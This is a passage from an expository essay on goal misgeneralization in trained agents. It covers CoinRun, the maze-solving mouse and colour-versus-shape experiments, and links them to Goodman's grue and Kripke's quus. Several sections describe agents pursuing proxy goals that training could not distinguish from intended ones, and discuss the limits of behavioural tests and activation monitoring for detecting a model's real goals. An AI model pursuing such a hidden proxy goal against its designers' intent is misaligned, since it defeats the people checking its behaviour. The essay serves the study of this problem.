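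Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training can leave a proxy goal in place if distinguishing levels are rare enough. They scale rewards so that returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy can then lose at most 1 on any level, and if it loses only on distinguishing levels, its average loss in training is at most their share, α. If training guarantees only an average return within ε of the best possible, and α is no larger than ε, then at least one policy that pursues the proxy everywhere meets that standard.

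The same policy can do very badly after training. If a share β of the levels it then faces distinguishes the goals, and pursuing the proxy can reduce the return by more than C on each of those levels, the policy's average return can fall more than β × C below the best possible. With β at 90% and C at 0.5, the loss can exceed 0.45, even if the policy's loss in training was only 0.001.

The theorem proves that such a policy exists among the acceptable ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave inductive bias out of it, so it gives no probability that training will find the policy. It also doesn't mean that the policy is hard to detect, since an observer can pick out the distinguishing levels, while the training method averages over all levels.

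### Grue emeralds and moved coins

Philosophers have long known arguments of this form, and Nelson Goodman coined the word "grue" for one of them. An object is grue if it is examined before a certain time t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined before t is green, and therefore also grue. An emerald first examined after t will be green if all emeralds are green, but blue if all emeralds are grue.

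Goodman concluded that "expect the future to be like the past" is not a usable rule until someone specifies in what respect the two should be alike. The CoinRun agent has always moved right and has always got the coin. On a level where the coin is behind it, the agent cannot do both, and either choice would continue one of these past patterns.

Goodman argued that we expect emeralds to stay green, rather than turn out to be grue, because people have long used "green" in predictions and have never used "grue". This explanation helps little with a trained network. The history of human predictions did not shape the agent's weights, and the fact that people find "get the coin" the natural description of the game is no evidence that the network learned it. "Go right" is also unlike "grue", because it is at least as simple as "get the coin" and mentions no arbitrary date. The CoinRun counterpart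 of grue would be a policy that gets the coin on every level up to some particular one and avoids it afterwards.

That strange policy suggests that the numbered argument may prove too much. For any finite record and any behavior on the next level, some policy fits the record perfectly and then behaves that way, even if the next level is an ordinary one. If the argument shows that nobody can predict what the agent will do when the coin is moved, it seems to show equally that nobody can predict what it will do tomorrow on the levels it has always mastered. The argument would then be just the old problem of induction applied to a video game.

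Sampling can limit how often the agent is likely to fail on ordinary levels. Suppose a tester runs the finished agent on 100,000 fresh, random levels and it succeeds on all of them. If its true failure rate were more than about three levels in 100,000, the chance of such a perfect result would have been below 5%. This follows from the formula (1 − α)ⁿ, where α is now the share of levels on which the agent fails. The test would almost immediately expose a policy that flees from coins on half of all ordinary levels. The calculation needs no theory of how the network works and assumes only that the tested levels and the levels the agent meets later are independent draws from the same generator.

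The bound doesn't cover levels with moved coins, because the ordinary generator never produces them. Even someone who fully trusts induction from a random sample to its population therefore can't tell from the sample alone whether the policy pursues the coin or the right-hand end. The numbered argument is valid against any prediction about unseen cases, but it matters in practice mainly when, as in CoinRun, a distribution shift means the sampling guarantee no longer applies and training could realistically produce either policy.

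Someone who trusts behavioral evidence can fairly answer that people often extrapolate far beyond their samples. An engineer who has tested a steel beam only with light loads can calculate roughly what load will bend it, because they know how steel behaves. A good enough theory of how networks learn might likewise let us predict that this network, trained on these levels, will run past the coin, and the five steps don't rule out such a theory.

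But then the reason to favor one goal over the other comes from the theory, not from the training behavior. Suppose one person is nearly sure that the agent pursues the coin, and another is nearly sure that it runs right. Seeing another million ordinary levels, where both goals produce the same behavior, would give neither of them a reason to change their mind. So a developer who cites the length of a clean record as a reason to believe in the intended goal, over a proxy that has always matched it, is relying on evidence that cannot distinguish the two. This seems right even if the developer's belief turns out to be true.

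### Quus, and the facts about a policy

The philosopher Saul Kripke used a similar device for a more radical purpose in his 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. His example is a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. Kripke defines an operation called quus, which gives the same result as plus if both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. Asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125. A skeptic objects that the person had always meant quus by "plus", so the answer should be 5 to match past usage. All the person's earlier sums fit both operations. Kripke calls the skeptic's suggestion "absolutely wild" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, 2022), but he asks what fact about the person makes it false.

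Kripke himself noticed the resemblance to Goodman's puzzle. In the passage that *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of 'Grue'* (1993) discusses, he contrasts two questions. Goodman asks why we should not predict that grass will go on being grue. Wittgenstein, as Kripke reads him, asks how anyone can say that we did not mean grue by "green" all along. The CoinRun question is like Goodman's because it is about what will happen next.

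Kripke's skeptic grants the speaker perfect access to every fact about their past behavior and mental life, and claims that those facts still could not determine whether the speaker meant plus or quus. On the usual reading, which *Kripke’s Wittgenstein’s Skepticism about Rules and Meaning* (2024) defends, the skeptic concludes that there is no fact about which operation the speaker meant. Kripke writes that "not even what an omniscient God would know" could establish which one it was.

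A CoinRun network's weights fix the probability of each action for every picture it can receive, and the number of possible pictures is enormous but finite. So there was already a fact about how the network would respond to a coin behind it before anyone moved a coin. An observer with only the training record does not know this fact, but a researcher with the network can discover it by running the network.

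Hannah Ginsborg reads Kripke in a way that brings the two arguments closer. On her reading, an essential step is a claim about knowledge: no evidence that speakers could obtain would justify them in saying that they meant plus. This resembles the claim that no training record would justify a belief in the coin goal. To conclude that there is no meaning at all, however, she needs a further premise, that people can mean something by a word only if they know how they ought to use it. Nothing similar holds for a network, which can have a definite policy even if no one, including the network itself, knows what the policy will do.

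One reply to Kripke is that the person meant plus because, if asked, they would have said 125. Kripke objects, as Jackman explains, that what matters is whether the person *should* have said 125, since people are also disposed to make mistakes. He also objects that a person's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too large for anyone to add, and the skeptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. Neither objection affects a prediction about CoinRun, because the prediction is about what the agent would do, mistakes included, and the network gives an output for every picture it can receive.

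Kripke argues that we can't answer the skeptic by saying that plus is a simpler hypothesis than quus, because simplicity can help people choose between hypotheses only if there is a fact for the hypotheses to be about. But there is such a fact about a trained network, so it makes sense to ask whether training is more likely to produce simpler policies, and to test this by experiment.

Kripke's puzzle comes back if we ask about the agent's goal instead of its movements. Suppose we have a complete list of what a network does with every possible picture, and it fetches the coin everywhere except beside one kind of pit. The network may be pursuing the coin and making a mistake near those pits, or it may be pursuing "the coin, unless it is beside such a pit" and making no mistakes. The list fits both descriptions, and because it is complete, no further test of that network's behavior could favor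 one over the other.

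## Whether the trained agent has either goal

The network that fails to fetch coins beside one kind of pit is a mild case of a general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the goals compatible with a complete policy can differ almost without limit. They write about an AI system that tries to infer what people want by watching them, but the mathematics applies equally to a trained network.

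They describe an agent as a reward function R plus a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. A perfect planner would turn the coin reward into the quickest safe route to every coin, and a flawed one would turn the same reward into worse play. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if

p(R) = π

An observer who knows the policy π completely still can't rule out any reward function, because the planner might output π no matter what reward function it receives. Amin and Singh's experimental unidentifiability shrinks as the observer watches an optimal agent in more environments. More environments don't help here, because the observer no longer assumes that the agent is optimal.

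Choosing the simplest pair would not reliably rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that writes it out, and some absurd pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be. In one, the agent wants nothing and its planner outputs π whatever the reward. In another, every action that π takes earns 1, every other action earns 0, and the planner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward. A third reverses the signs, so the agent loses 1 for every action it takes and the planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. Writing out these pairs requires little more than a description of π, and no compatible pair can be much shorter than that description, because applying p to R yields π.

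Reversing the signs in a sensible pair also leaves the policy unchanged. An agent that wants to reach the right-hand end and plans skillfully has the same policy as one that wants to avoid it and plans as badly as possible. The two descriptions are about equally long, so we can't distinguish a goal from its opposite by preferring the simpler description.

The proof assumes a programming language in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code. In a contrived language, the sensible pair could have the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible descriptions of people are more complex than the absurd ones, because human biases are intricate. This conjecture may hold less well for a network that plays one video game, but the result about opposite goals doesn't depend on it.

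All compatible pairs share the same policy, so someone who knows the whole policy can predict the agent without choosing among them. The choice matters to an observer who has seen only part of the policy and uses a goal to fill in the rest. "It likes doing whatever it did" fits the CoinRun record but doesn't predict what the agent will do on a level with the coin behind it. "It pursues the coin and plans well" does, but only because it includes an assumption about planning. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observation alone cannot supply them. They argue that people must share many of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want.

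### Agents, devices and a grid

Langosco and colleagues make an assumption of this kind explicit in their formal definition of goal misgeneralization. They borrow a framework from Orseau and colleagues that compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in one run:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The agent mixture, p_agt, sums the probability of the trajectory under every candidate goal R, weighted by the goal's prior probability η(R). The device mixture, p_dev, does the same for devices, which are policies that simply respond to their inputs. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and its trajectories there are, on average, more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. The assumption about planning is in p(τ | R), the probability that an agent with goal R would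 produce trajectory τ.

The team tried the definition on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Each candidate goal was to reach a particular square. An agent headed for its goal but took a random step with probability ε, and the calculation averaged over all values of ε from 0 to 1. A device was a small table that gave one move for each kind of square ahead (empty, wall, start or goal), again with random errors. No network took part. The team scripted four types of run and computed how probable each was:

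| Scripted run | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the goal, which is in its usual square | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest path to the usual square, although the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps, unless the run meets a memorized path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest path to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

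Lower numbers in the middle columns mean a better explanation. For the run that heads for the wrong square, the gap of 15.9 favors the agent explanation by a factor of about eight million. For the random steps, the device explanation is only slightly better. A run of 50 random choices among four moves has a −log probability of 50 × ln 4, or 69.3, so the device explanation did no better than guessing.

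The comparison therefore distinguishes purposeful from aimless movement. To infer which goal an agent has, Langosco and colleagues use Bayes' rule, with the probability of each goal proportional to p(τ | R) η(R), the probability of the path τ given the reward function R times the prior probability of R. When the goal is in its usual square, "reach the usual square" and "reach the goal" make the same path equally probable, so the odds between them remain equal to the prior odds.

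The conclusion also depends on which devices the researcher allows. A table with four entries can't vary its route with its position on the grid, so it is a weak rival. In CoinRun, "press right, and jump when something is in the way" is also a device, and it might explain much of the trained agent's play. Langosco and colleagues computed the mixtures only for the grid. They acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

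### Goals as tasks done well

Shah and colleagues use a looser definition. They call a system's behavior consistent with a goal in some setting if one can view the behavior as solving the corresponding task, meaning that the system performs the task well there without further training. This draws on the intentional stance, the philosophical idea of predicting something by treating it as a rational agent. The system doesn't have to represent the goal internally or desire to pursue it, and its behavior can be consistent with several goals at once.

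Shah and colleagues describe an agent that has to visit colored spheres in an order it doesn't know. In training, it learns to follow a partner that visits them in the correct order. Its behavior is consistent with two goals, visiting the spheres in the correct order and imitating the partner. When Shah and colleagues substituted a partner that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it and accumulating negative reward, although it could observe that reward. Of the two goals, only imitating the partner was consistent with this behavior.

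On this definition, the agent had both goals in training, and no further fact settles which one it had. The open question is which goal will still describe it later. The definition is useful for forecasting, but it leaves some agents without a clear goal. Shah and colleagues choose examples in which the system scores close to the maximum on some non-trivial task in the new setting. A mouse that takes the cheese in seven mazes out of ten and heads somewhere else in the others does not score close to the maximum at seeking either the cheese or the corner.

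### A mouse that often takes the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained one network with the cheese always in the corner, and others with the cheese at a random spot in a square region at the top right. In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the network trained with a region of 5 by 5 squares. This network has 3.5 million weights, takes the whole maze as input at each step and has no memory of earlier steps.

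This network's training separated the cheese from the corner a little. A mouse that went to the corner square and stopped there would have missed most of the rewards in the larger mazes, because the cheese was usually on another square of the region. In 3-by-3 and 5-by-5 mazes, the region covered the whole maze, so the cheese could be anywhere. But a mouse that first headed for the top right and then looked for the cheese would have done nearly as well as one that always went straight for it.

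When the cheese can be anywhere in a large maze, the paths to the cheese and to the corner often overlap at first. Mini and colleagues call the square where the paths split the decision square. They ran the network on 10,000 random mazes and discarded those that had no decision square or had the cheese in the region where it was placed during training. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 mazes. In an earlier forum post with the same title, Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) reported 69.1% for a different sample.

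So a network that researchers chose as an example of goal misgeneralization got the cheese in most of the mazes where reaching it meant leaving the route to the corner. Its choices were also partly predictable. Mini and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns a few measurements of a maze into a probability that the mouse will reach the cheese. With three measurements, it predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of held-out mazes. Always guessing "cheese" would have been correct in 71.4%, so the formula removed more than a third of the errors. The forum post's version used four measurements and reached 83.3%.

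The most useful measurement was the straight-line distance between the cheese and the top right corner. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.9%. The mouse was more likely to take the cheese when it was closer to the corner, even though reaching it in these mazes always meant leaving the path to the corner. The mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner in one maze, but would not make a two-square detour in another where the cheese was farther from the corner.

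The number of steps from the decision square to the cheese also mattered, which is less surprising. Reward discounting favors near cheese over far cheese, and because the mouse picks its moves partly at random, a long path gives it more chances to stray. The team was more excited by the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, because a mouse that planned to maximize discounted reward would consider the number of steps and ignore that distance.

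The evidence for this visual effect is weak, however. The two distances are highly correlated (0.886), so their effects are hard to separate. Peli and Alex, two members of the team, report in a follow-up, *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*, that the straight-line distance added no accuracy in a second batch of 10,000 runs. They are confident about the other two measurements but only weakly believe in this one. Alex writes that he would no longer present it as a headline result.

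In some mazes the mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the corner, so describing it as having two competing goals doesn't quite fit its behavior either. Turner and colleagues say they at first dismissed such cases as exceptions. They favor shard theory, which holds that training produces several influences on behavior, each strongest in situations like those where it earned reward. If so, the influence of the cheese should be strongest near the top right, as the statistics suggest.

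But a single odd goal might fit the behavior too. Peli and Alex sketch a mouse that gets more reward on each turn the closer it is to the corner, gets a fixed bonus for the cheese, discounts the future and doesn't know that taking the cheese ends the run. They doubt that this model would survive a detailed test, but they note that one can't tell from choices at the decision square alone whether a mouse's priorities shift along the way or it has a fixed but peculiar reward function. This is a small-scale version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Maps of what the network would do at every square of a maze provide more evidence, because a fixed goal has to fit all those moves together.

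### What the forecasters knew

Before publishing any results, the team invited readers to predict them. Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, posted the invitation, *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, under his forum name, TurnTrout. The post described the training and the network but not how the mouse behaved when the cheese was elsewhere.

Several readers expected mixed behavior. One predicted that the mouse would head for the top right but turn aside for cheese within about five squares. Another expected it to take the cheese if the maze was small or the cheese was in the top right quarter, and to do so less often as the distance from the training region grew. This prediction is close to the strongest pattern in the statistics. A third expected the mouse to pursue the cheese in very small mazes, but to go to the top right before searching for the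 cheese in very large ones.

Not everyone agreed. One reply gave an 80% probability to the network having a single objective that it plans for, and 15% to it having several goals that depend on the situation. Another gave 99% to something weirder than either.

The readers who explained their forecasts reasoned mostly from the design of the network and the mazes. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors all over the picture, so one that has learned to spot cheese in the top right can probably spot it elsewhere. The mouse always starts at the bottom left, so training seldom required it to move down or left, and its skill at fetching cheese in those directions should fade sooner. Maze sizes varied, so "top right" was not a fixed place in the picture. The only behavioral fact these readers needed was that the mouse reliably reached the cheese in training, which a pure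 cheese-seeker would have done too.

These forecasts are some evidence, though not strong evidence, that knowing the training setup can help a forecaster predict more than the training record alone would allow. Only a handful of readers replied at length, and the one who predicted the turn within five squares had talked to the team and admitted to knowing something of the results already. The questions were also suggestive, because they defined decision squares and asked whether the policy would combine a part that pursues cheese with a part that pursues the corner. Hardly any forecasts included an overall rate to compare with the result of about 70%.

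The same knowledge of the network could also mislead. The distance from the cheese to the corner strongly affected how well the mouse pursued the cheese. Someone who relied only on the fact that convolutional layers treat every part of the picture alike would have expected the mouse to pursue cheese equally well everywhere. When a reader asked about this after the results came out, Turner's team had no full explanation.

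### Inside the maze network

Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network for activations that track the cheese's position. Activations are the numbers the network computes on the way from the picture to an action. About halfway through, the network has 32,768 of them, arranged in 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid that roughly follows the layout of the picture. The team moved the cheese around and found 11 channels in which the high values moved with it.

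A channel could track the cheese without affecting what the mouse does, so the team ran the network on one maze but replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from another maze. If the channels matter only because they carry the cheese's position, the swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most probable move at the decision square in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was in a different place.

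The difference is large, but the 11% means that the channels carry something besides the position of the cheese. The result was weaker when averaged over every square of 30 mazes. The swap changed the action probabilities by 0.88% with the cheese in the same place and by 1.26% with the cheese elsewhere, compared with 0.60% and 0.54% for 11 channels chosen at random. In the forum post, Turner calls this somewhat weaker than he would have expected if the team's hypothesis were true. An average over all squares may hide large changes at the few where the mouse has a real choice, and the team may have picked channels that have large effects in general.

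In one experiment, the team set a single activation in channel 55, one of the 11 channels, to +5.5, as if the cheese were at the corresponding place in the maze. The mouse then often went to that place and ignored the real cheese, but it was harder to steer to places far from the route to the top right.

Mini and colleagues measured this control as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct move on the path to a target. Over all squares of 13-by-13 mazes, the mean was 0.647 when they changed channel 55 and 0.695 when they changed all 11 channels. If each move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would complete the path without a wrong move about 1.3% of the time. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of these edits, so the network must have other ways of following the cheese that the team did not find.

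The team also suppressed the pursuit of cheese by recording the activations with and without cheese in a maze and subtracting the difference at every step. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese. Adding the difference had no effect. Adding a comparable "top right" difference drew the mouse more strongly to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the corner less attractive. The study found channels for the cheese but none for the corner, so its account of the network's internals covers only one side of the choice at the decision square.

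### Belief, motive and value

A commenter on the forum post asked why the team described channel 55 as part of a motivation to seek cheese, when it might only hold the network's belief about where the cheese is. A mouse that pursues cheese but has a false belief about the cheese's location would also walk to the wrong square. The team replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse toward a target that is normally where the cheese is, so changing the cheese's apparent location is one way of changing the motivation. A team member added that different channels seem to encourage pursuit under slightly different conditions, which a record of location alone would not do.

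The reply is reasonable as a choice of words, but the two readings have different consequences. If channel 55 only marks the cheese, finding it shows only that the network can perceive the cheese, which was never in much doubt. The CoinRun network might mark coins in the same way while its agent still runs past them. Predicting what an agent will do when the coin is moved also requires knowing how the network's later layers use the mark.

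Langosco and colleagues found that a part of the CoinRun agent's network that looks like a goal can mispredict what the agent does. Their training method uses a critic, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from each position, and an actor, which picks the moves. The two share most of the network. If any single number represents the agent's goal, the critic's estimate is a natural candidate. On 950 test images, the estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. On levels with a passable end wall, the critic gave its highest value to positions just in front of the wall, but the agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop or turn back.

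### How far internal evidence can be trusted

The argument about identical records considers only behavior in training, so it does not apply to evidence from inside the network. If two networks of the same design act differently in even one situation, their weights must differ. An observer with the weights therefore has evidence that could favor one policy over the other, and the likelihood ratio need not be 1.

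The simplest way to use that evidence is to run the network on a picture with the coin moved. Interpretability research, the study of how networks work inside, aims to find the difference without first knowing which situation would reveal it. The maze study doesn't demonstrate this, because the team already knew that the cheese and the corner were the candidates, and it studied what the channels do by moving the cheese outside the training region. The team's best predictions of the mouse's choices also came from distances in the maze, while it used the activations to explain and alter those choices. A harder test would be to study a network using only training mazes and then predict what it will do in others.

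Researchers have become less likely to obtain a complete account of how a large AI model's network works. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it can measure progress directly. Anthropic's interpretability team worked for years toward a full understanding of networks' mechanisms, but it now gives priority to research that could help safety work within about 18 months, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

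One of Lindsey's reasons for the change is that behavior is becoming less informative. Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's output may miss more of what led to its actions. Investigations of AI misconduct also often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and two models with different reasons could leave the same transcript.

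The tools for finding out are improving, but they mostly detect concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a new version of a method for listing the concepts a language model represents at its middle layers. In their tests, it detected the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions, partly because it discards noisy data and filters out spurious words. They describe the result as preliminary. This kind of readout has the same limitation as channel 55, since a model can represent a coin without pursuing it. Lindsey writes that as models do more reasoning without writing it out, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects their activations directly.

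## What decides the outcome when the data do not

In CoinRun training, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward, but every run still had to produce some policy. The random seed decided part of the outcome, and inductive bias decided the rest. Inductive bias depends on the network design, the learning algorithm and the image format, which all stay the same when researchers retrain an agent with a new seed.

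A good enough theory of that bias could in principle predict what an agent will do when the coin moves. How well this works in practice depends on how strong the bias is, how much the random seed matters, and how researchers find out what the bias is.

### Why a proxy may be easier to learn

One reason Langosco and colleagues give for expecting training to favor a proxy is that the proxy may rely on simpler features, or on features that the network picks up more readily. In CoinRun, a policy that runs right has to recognize gaps and monsters but not coins.

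The other reason is that a proxy may be denser, so the agent makes progress on it more often than it earns reward. In Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key, so it collects keys at least as often as it earns reward, and always earlier. Collecting a key earns no reward, but the agent can expect more reward once it holds one, so training strengthens the moves that led to it. Langosco and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

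Both reasons are plausible, but the team did not test them separately, and it left open which proxies agents are most likely to learn. It also ran an experiment in which neither candidate was obviously easier. The team trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze, so position could not guide it. They then tested it in mazes that held a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, where it had to follow either color or shape. The mouse chose the yellow gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding trials where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

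The 89% result suggests that these networks prefer color to shape, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears because the mouse probably could not see the line in many trials. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shrinking the picture to 64 by 64 pixels erased the line in about half of the levels and the gem in only about a fifth. A mouse with no preference, which went to whichever object it could see and otherwise chose at random, would therefore have reached the gem first about 65% of the time, well below 89%. A mouse that always took a visible gem would have done so 80% to 90% of the time.

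### A thousand retrained agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the experiment to remove this flaw. They used 5-by-5 mazes without dead ends and drew the objects in pure colors, large enough to see. A training run now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

In the basic experiment, the researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, and tested each one on the same 1,000 new levels. A trained agent needed about four steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for one that moved at random, so the researchers could easily tell a change of preference from a loss of skill. An agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible second one about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted choosing an object first in 80% of levels as a full preference.

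Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original study. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents went for the line, while others still went for the gem, and most kept their skill. A preference for color over shape can't explain the switch, because the gem was the only yellow object in both tests.

The explanation they propose lies in how a computer stores color. The network receives each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is full red plus full green, so on a black background the objects look like this:

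| Object | In the red grid | In the green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (used in training) | a line | a line |
| Yellow gem | a gem | a gem |
| Red line | a line | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | a line |

A network could learn the task from either grid alone. A red line would not appear in the green grid, so a network that relied on that grid would go to the gem. A green line would appear there exactly as the training line did. For a network that relied on the red grid, the two colors would switch roles. Nothing in the training favored one grid over the other, apart from accidents such as background colors.

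Several results support this account. The original backgrounds were unevenly colored. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the tests with red and green lines gave much more similar results. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, these agents split roughly evenly, and many showed no strong preference. An agent's choice between the two lines also helped predict its choice between the red line and the yellow gem, accounting for 56% of the variation.

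That leaves 44%, and another result doesn't fit. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line shows up only in the red grid, so they expected the agents to agree. But when given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, the agents again split about evenly, and the researchers say they can't explain why.

To look for rare behavior, they also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which shows up in all three grids. Agent-439 was the only capable agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Training only 100 agents would have left about an 82% chance of missing a type that occurs once in 512. The true frequency is very uncertain, because a single case is compatible with anything from about one in 20,000 to one in 90. The researchers also searched for oddities across 11 tests, so some agent was likely to stand out. Still,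 Agent-439 chose the gem consistently over 1,000 levels, so its preference was not a fluke of testing.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that a maze of 25 squares may be too simple to teach a network anything like the concept of a line. Their results are better evidence about how much the random seed can change the outcome than about whether larger networks favor color or shape.

### Underspecification

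*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. These models may differ greatly on other kinds of data.

One of their examples involves no neural network. In a standard model of an epidemic, the number of infected people at first grows at a rate of

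β − 1/D

where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. Suppose it is 0.2 per day. With β = 0.3 and D = 10, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak. With β = 0.7 and D = 2, the early curve is the same, but the peak is below 5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early data by gradual adjustment, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting had started.

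They found the same kind of spread in large networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, that differed only in the random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on ordinary images did not detectably predict its score on the altered images.

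D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where using the wrong feature improves the training score. For instance, surgeons often mark suspicious skin lesions with ink, so a classifier that uses the ink scores better in training than one that ignores it. In such cases, retraining should reproduce the same fault each time, whereas underspecification shows up as differences between training runs.

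This test works in only one direction, however, because agreement among retrained agents is no sign that the training data settled the goal. A strong enough inductive bias can push every run to the same solution even when the data leave the choice open. Langosco and colleagues report that their agents behaved consistently across several seeds, although ordinary CoinRun levels contain nothing that favors the right-hand end over the coin.

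More recent studies have found large differences between seeds in other systems. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) examines language models adapted to transcribe speech. Across six seeds, the error rate varied by 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those used in training, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. All six runs started from the same weights, so the differences must have come from randomness during training, probably the order of the data.

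Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied a case closer to CoinRun, in which two rules fit the training examples perfectly. They trained small language models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" A model could learn to move the main auxiliary verb, which is correct English, or the first one. The two rules give different results for a sentence like "The dog that can swim will bark", where moving the first auxiliary gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" On such sentences, a model scores 100% if it follows the English rule and 0% if it moves the first auxiliary.

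With 80 seeds per setting, most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Three-layer models clustered around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently. Individual six-layer models were therefore more consistent, but the seed could still determine which rule a model followed.

Not all differences between seeds last. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that language models trained from different seeds give to the next word or word fragment. The models first became more alike, then diverged, and then slowly grew alike again. Larger models went through this last phase faster, and the smaller ones never reached it. This is evidence that chance does not entirely decide how a large model turns out. But the models agreed less about rare words, which had the fewest examples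 in training, than about common ones. A situation that training never includes is an extreme case of having few examples.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young made the most thorough attempt to predict goals from training. They trained 298 agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained some of the agents again with a different object. Some mazes also contained a distractor that earned no reward. After training, they tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects and recorded which object it reached first over 100 episodes.

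Their method predicts these choices from a description of the training alone. It assigns every object a value v, the sum of the values of its color and shape, and takes the probability that an agent reaches object a before object b to be

P(a) = e^(v_a) / (1 + e^(v_a) + e^(v_b))

The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither. The method then simulates training by raising the values of the goal object's features. Some features gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another. Brown and Young estimated these effects with 57 numbers shared by all 298 agents, although each agent's network has 4.8 million weights. By their estimates, if all values start at zero, an agent trained on a red cross should value a blue cross about 63% as much as the red cross, but a red diamond only 29% as much.

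The method correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in about 88% of cases, excluding near-ties. When Brown and Young also excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object, the figure was 79%. The method did almost as well on types of training that they had not used to estimate the 57 numbers. It also had some success in using agents trained in one stage to predict the behavior of agents trained in two, although the first goal often still influenced behavior after the second stage.

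This is good evidence that knowing the bias can restore much of the prediction. But Brown and Young estimated the bias from choices that hundreds of similar agents made between objects in new combinations, which is the same kind of evidence as a CoinRun test with a moved coin. They could not have fitted the 57 numbers from the training records alone.

The experiments also used only one seed per agent, so nobody knows how many of the wrong predictions came from faults in the method and how many from luck. If half of all runs with the same setup produce an agent that prefers the line and the other half one that prefers the gem, no description of the setup can predict a single agent's choice better than chance.

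Brown and Young's agents generally chose objects more by shape than by color, the reverse of what the original maze study suggested. One possible reason is that their objects filled squares of 16 by 16 pixels, while the line and the gem in the original mazes were often only one to four pixels, too small to show much shape. The networks also differed. However, one of Brown and Young's agents, trained on a red diamond, strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, the color of the maze walls, had the least influence of any color.

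### Whether networks prefer simple goals

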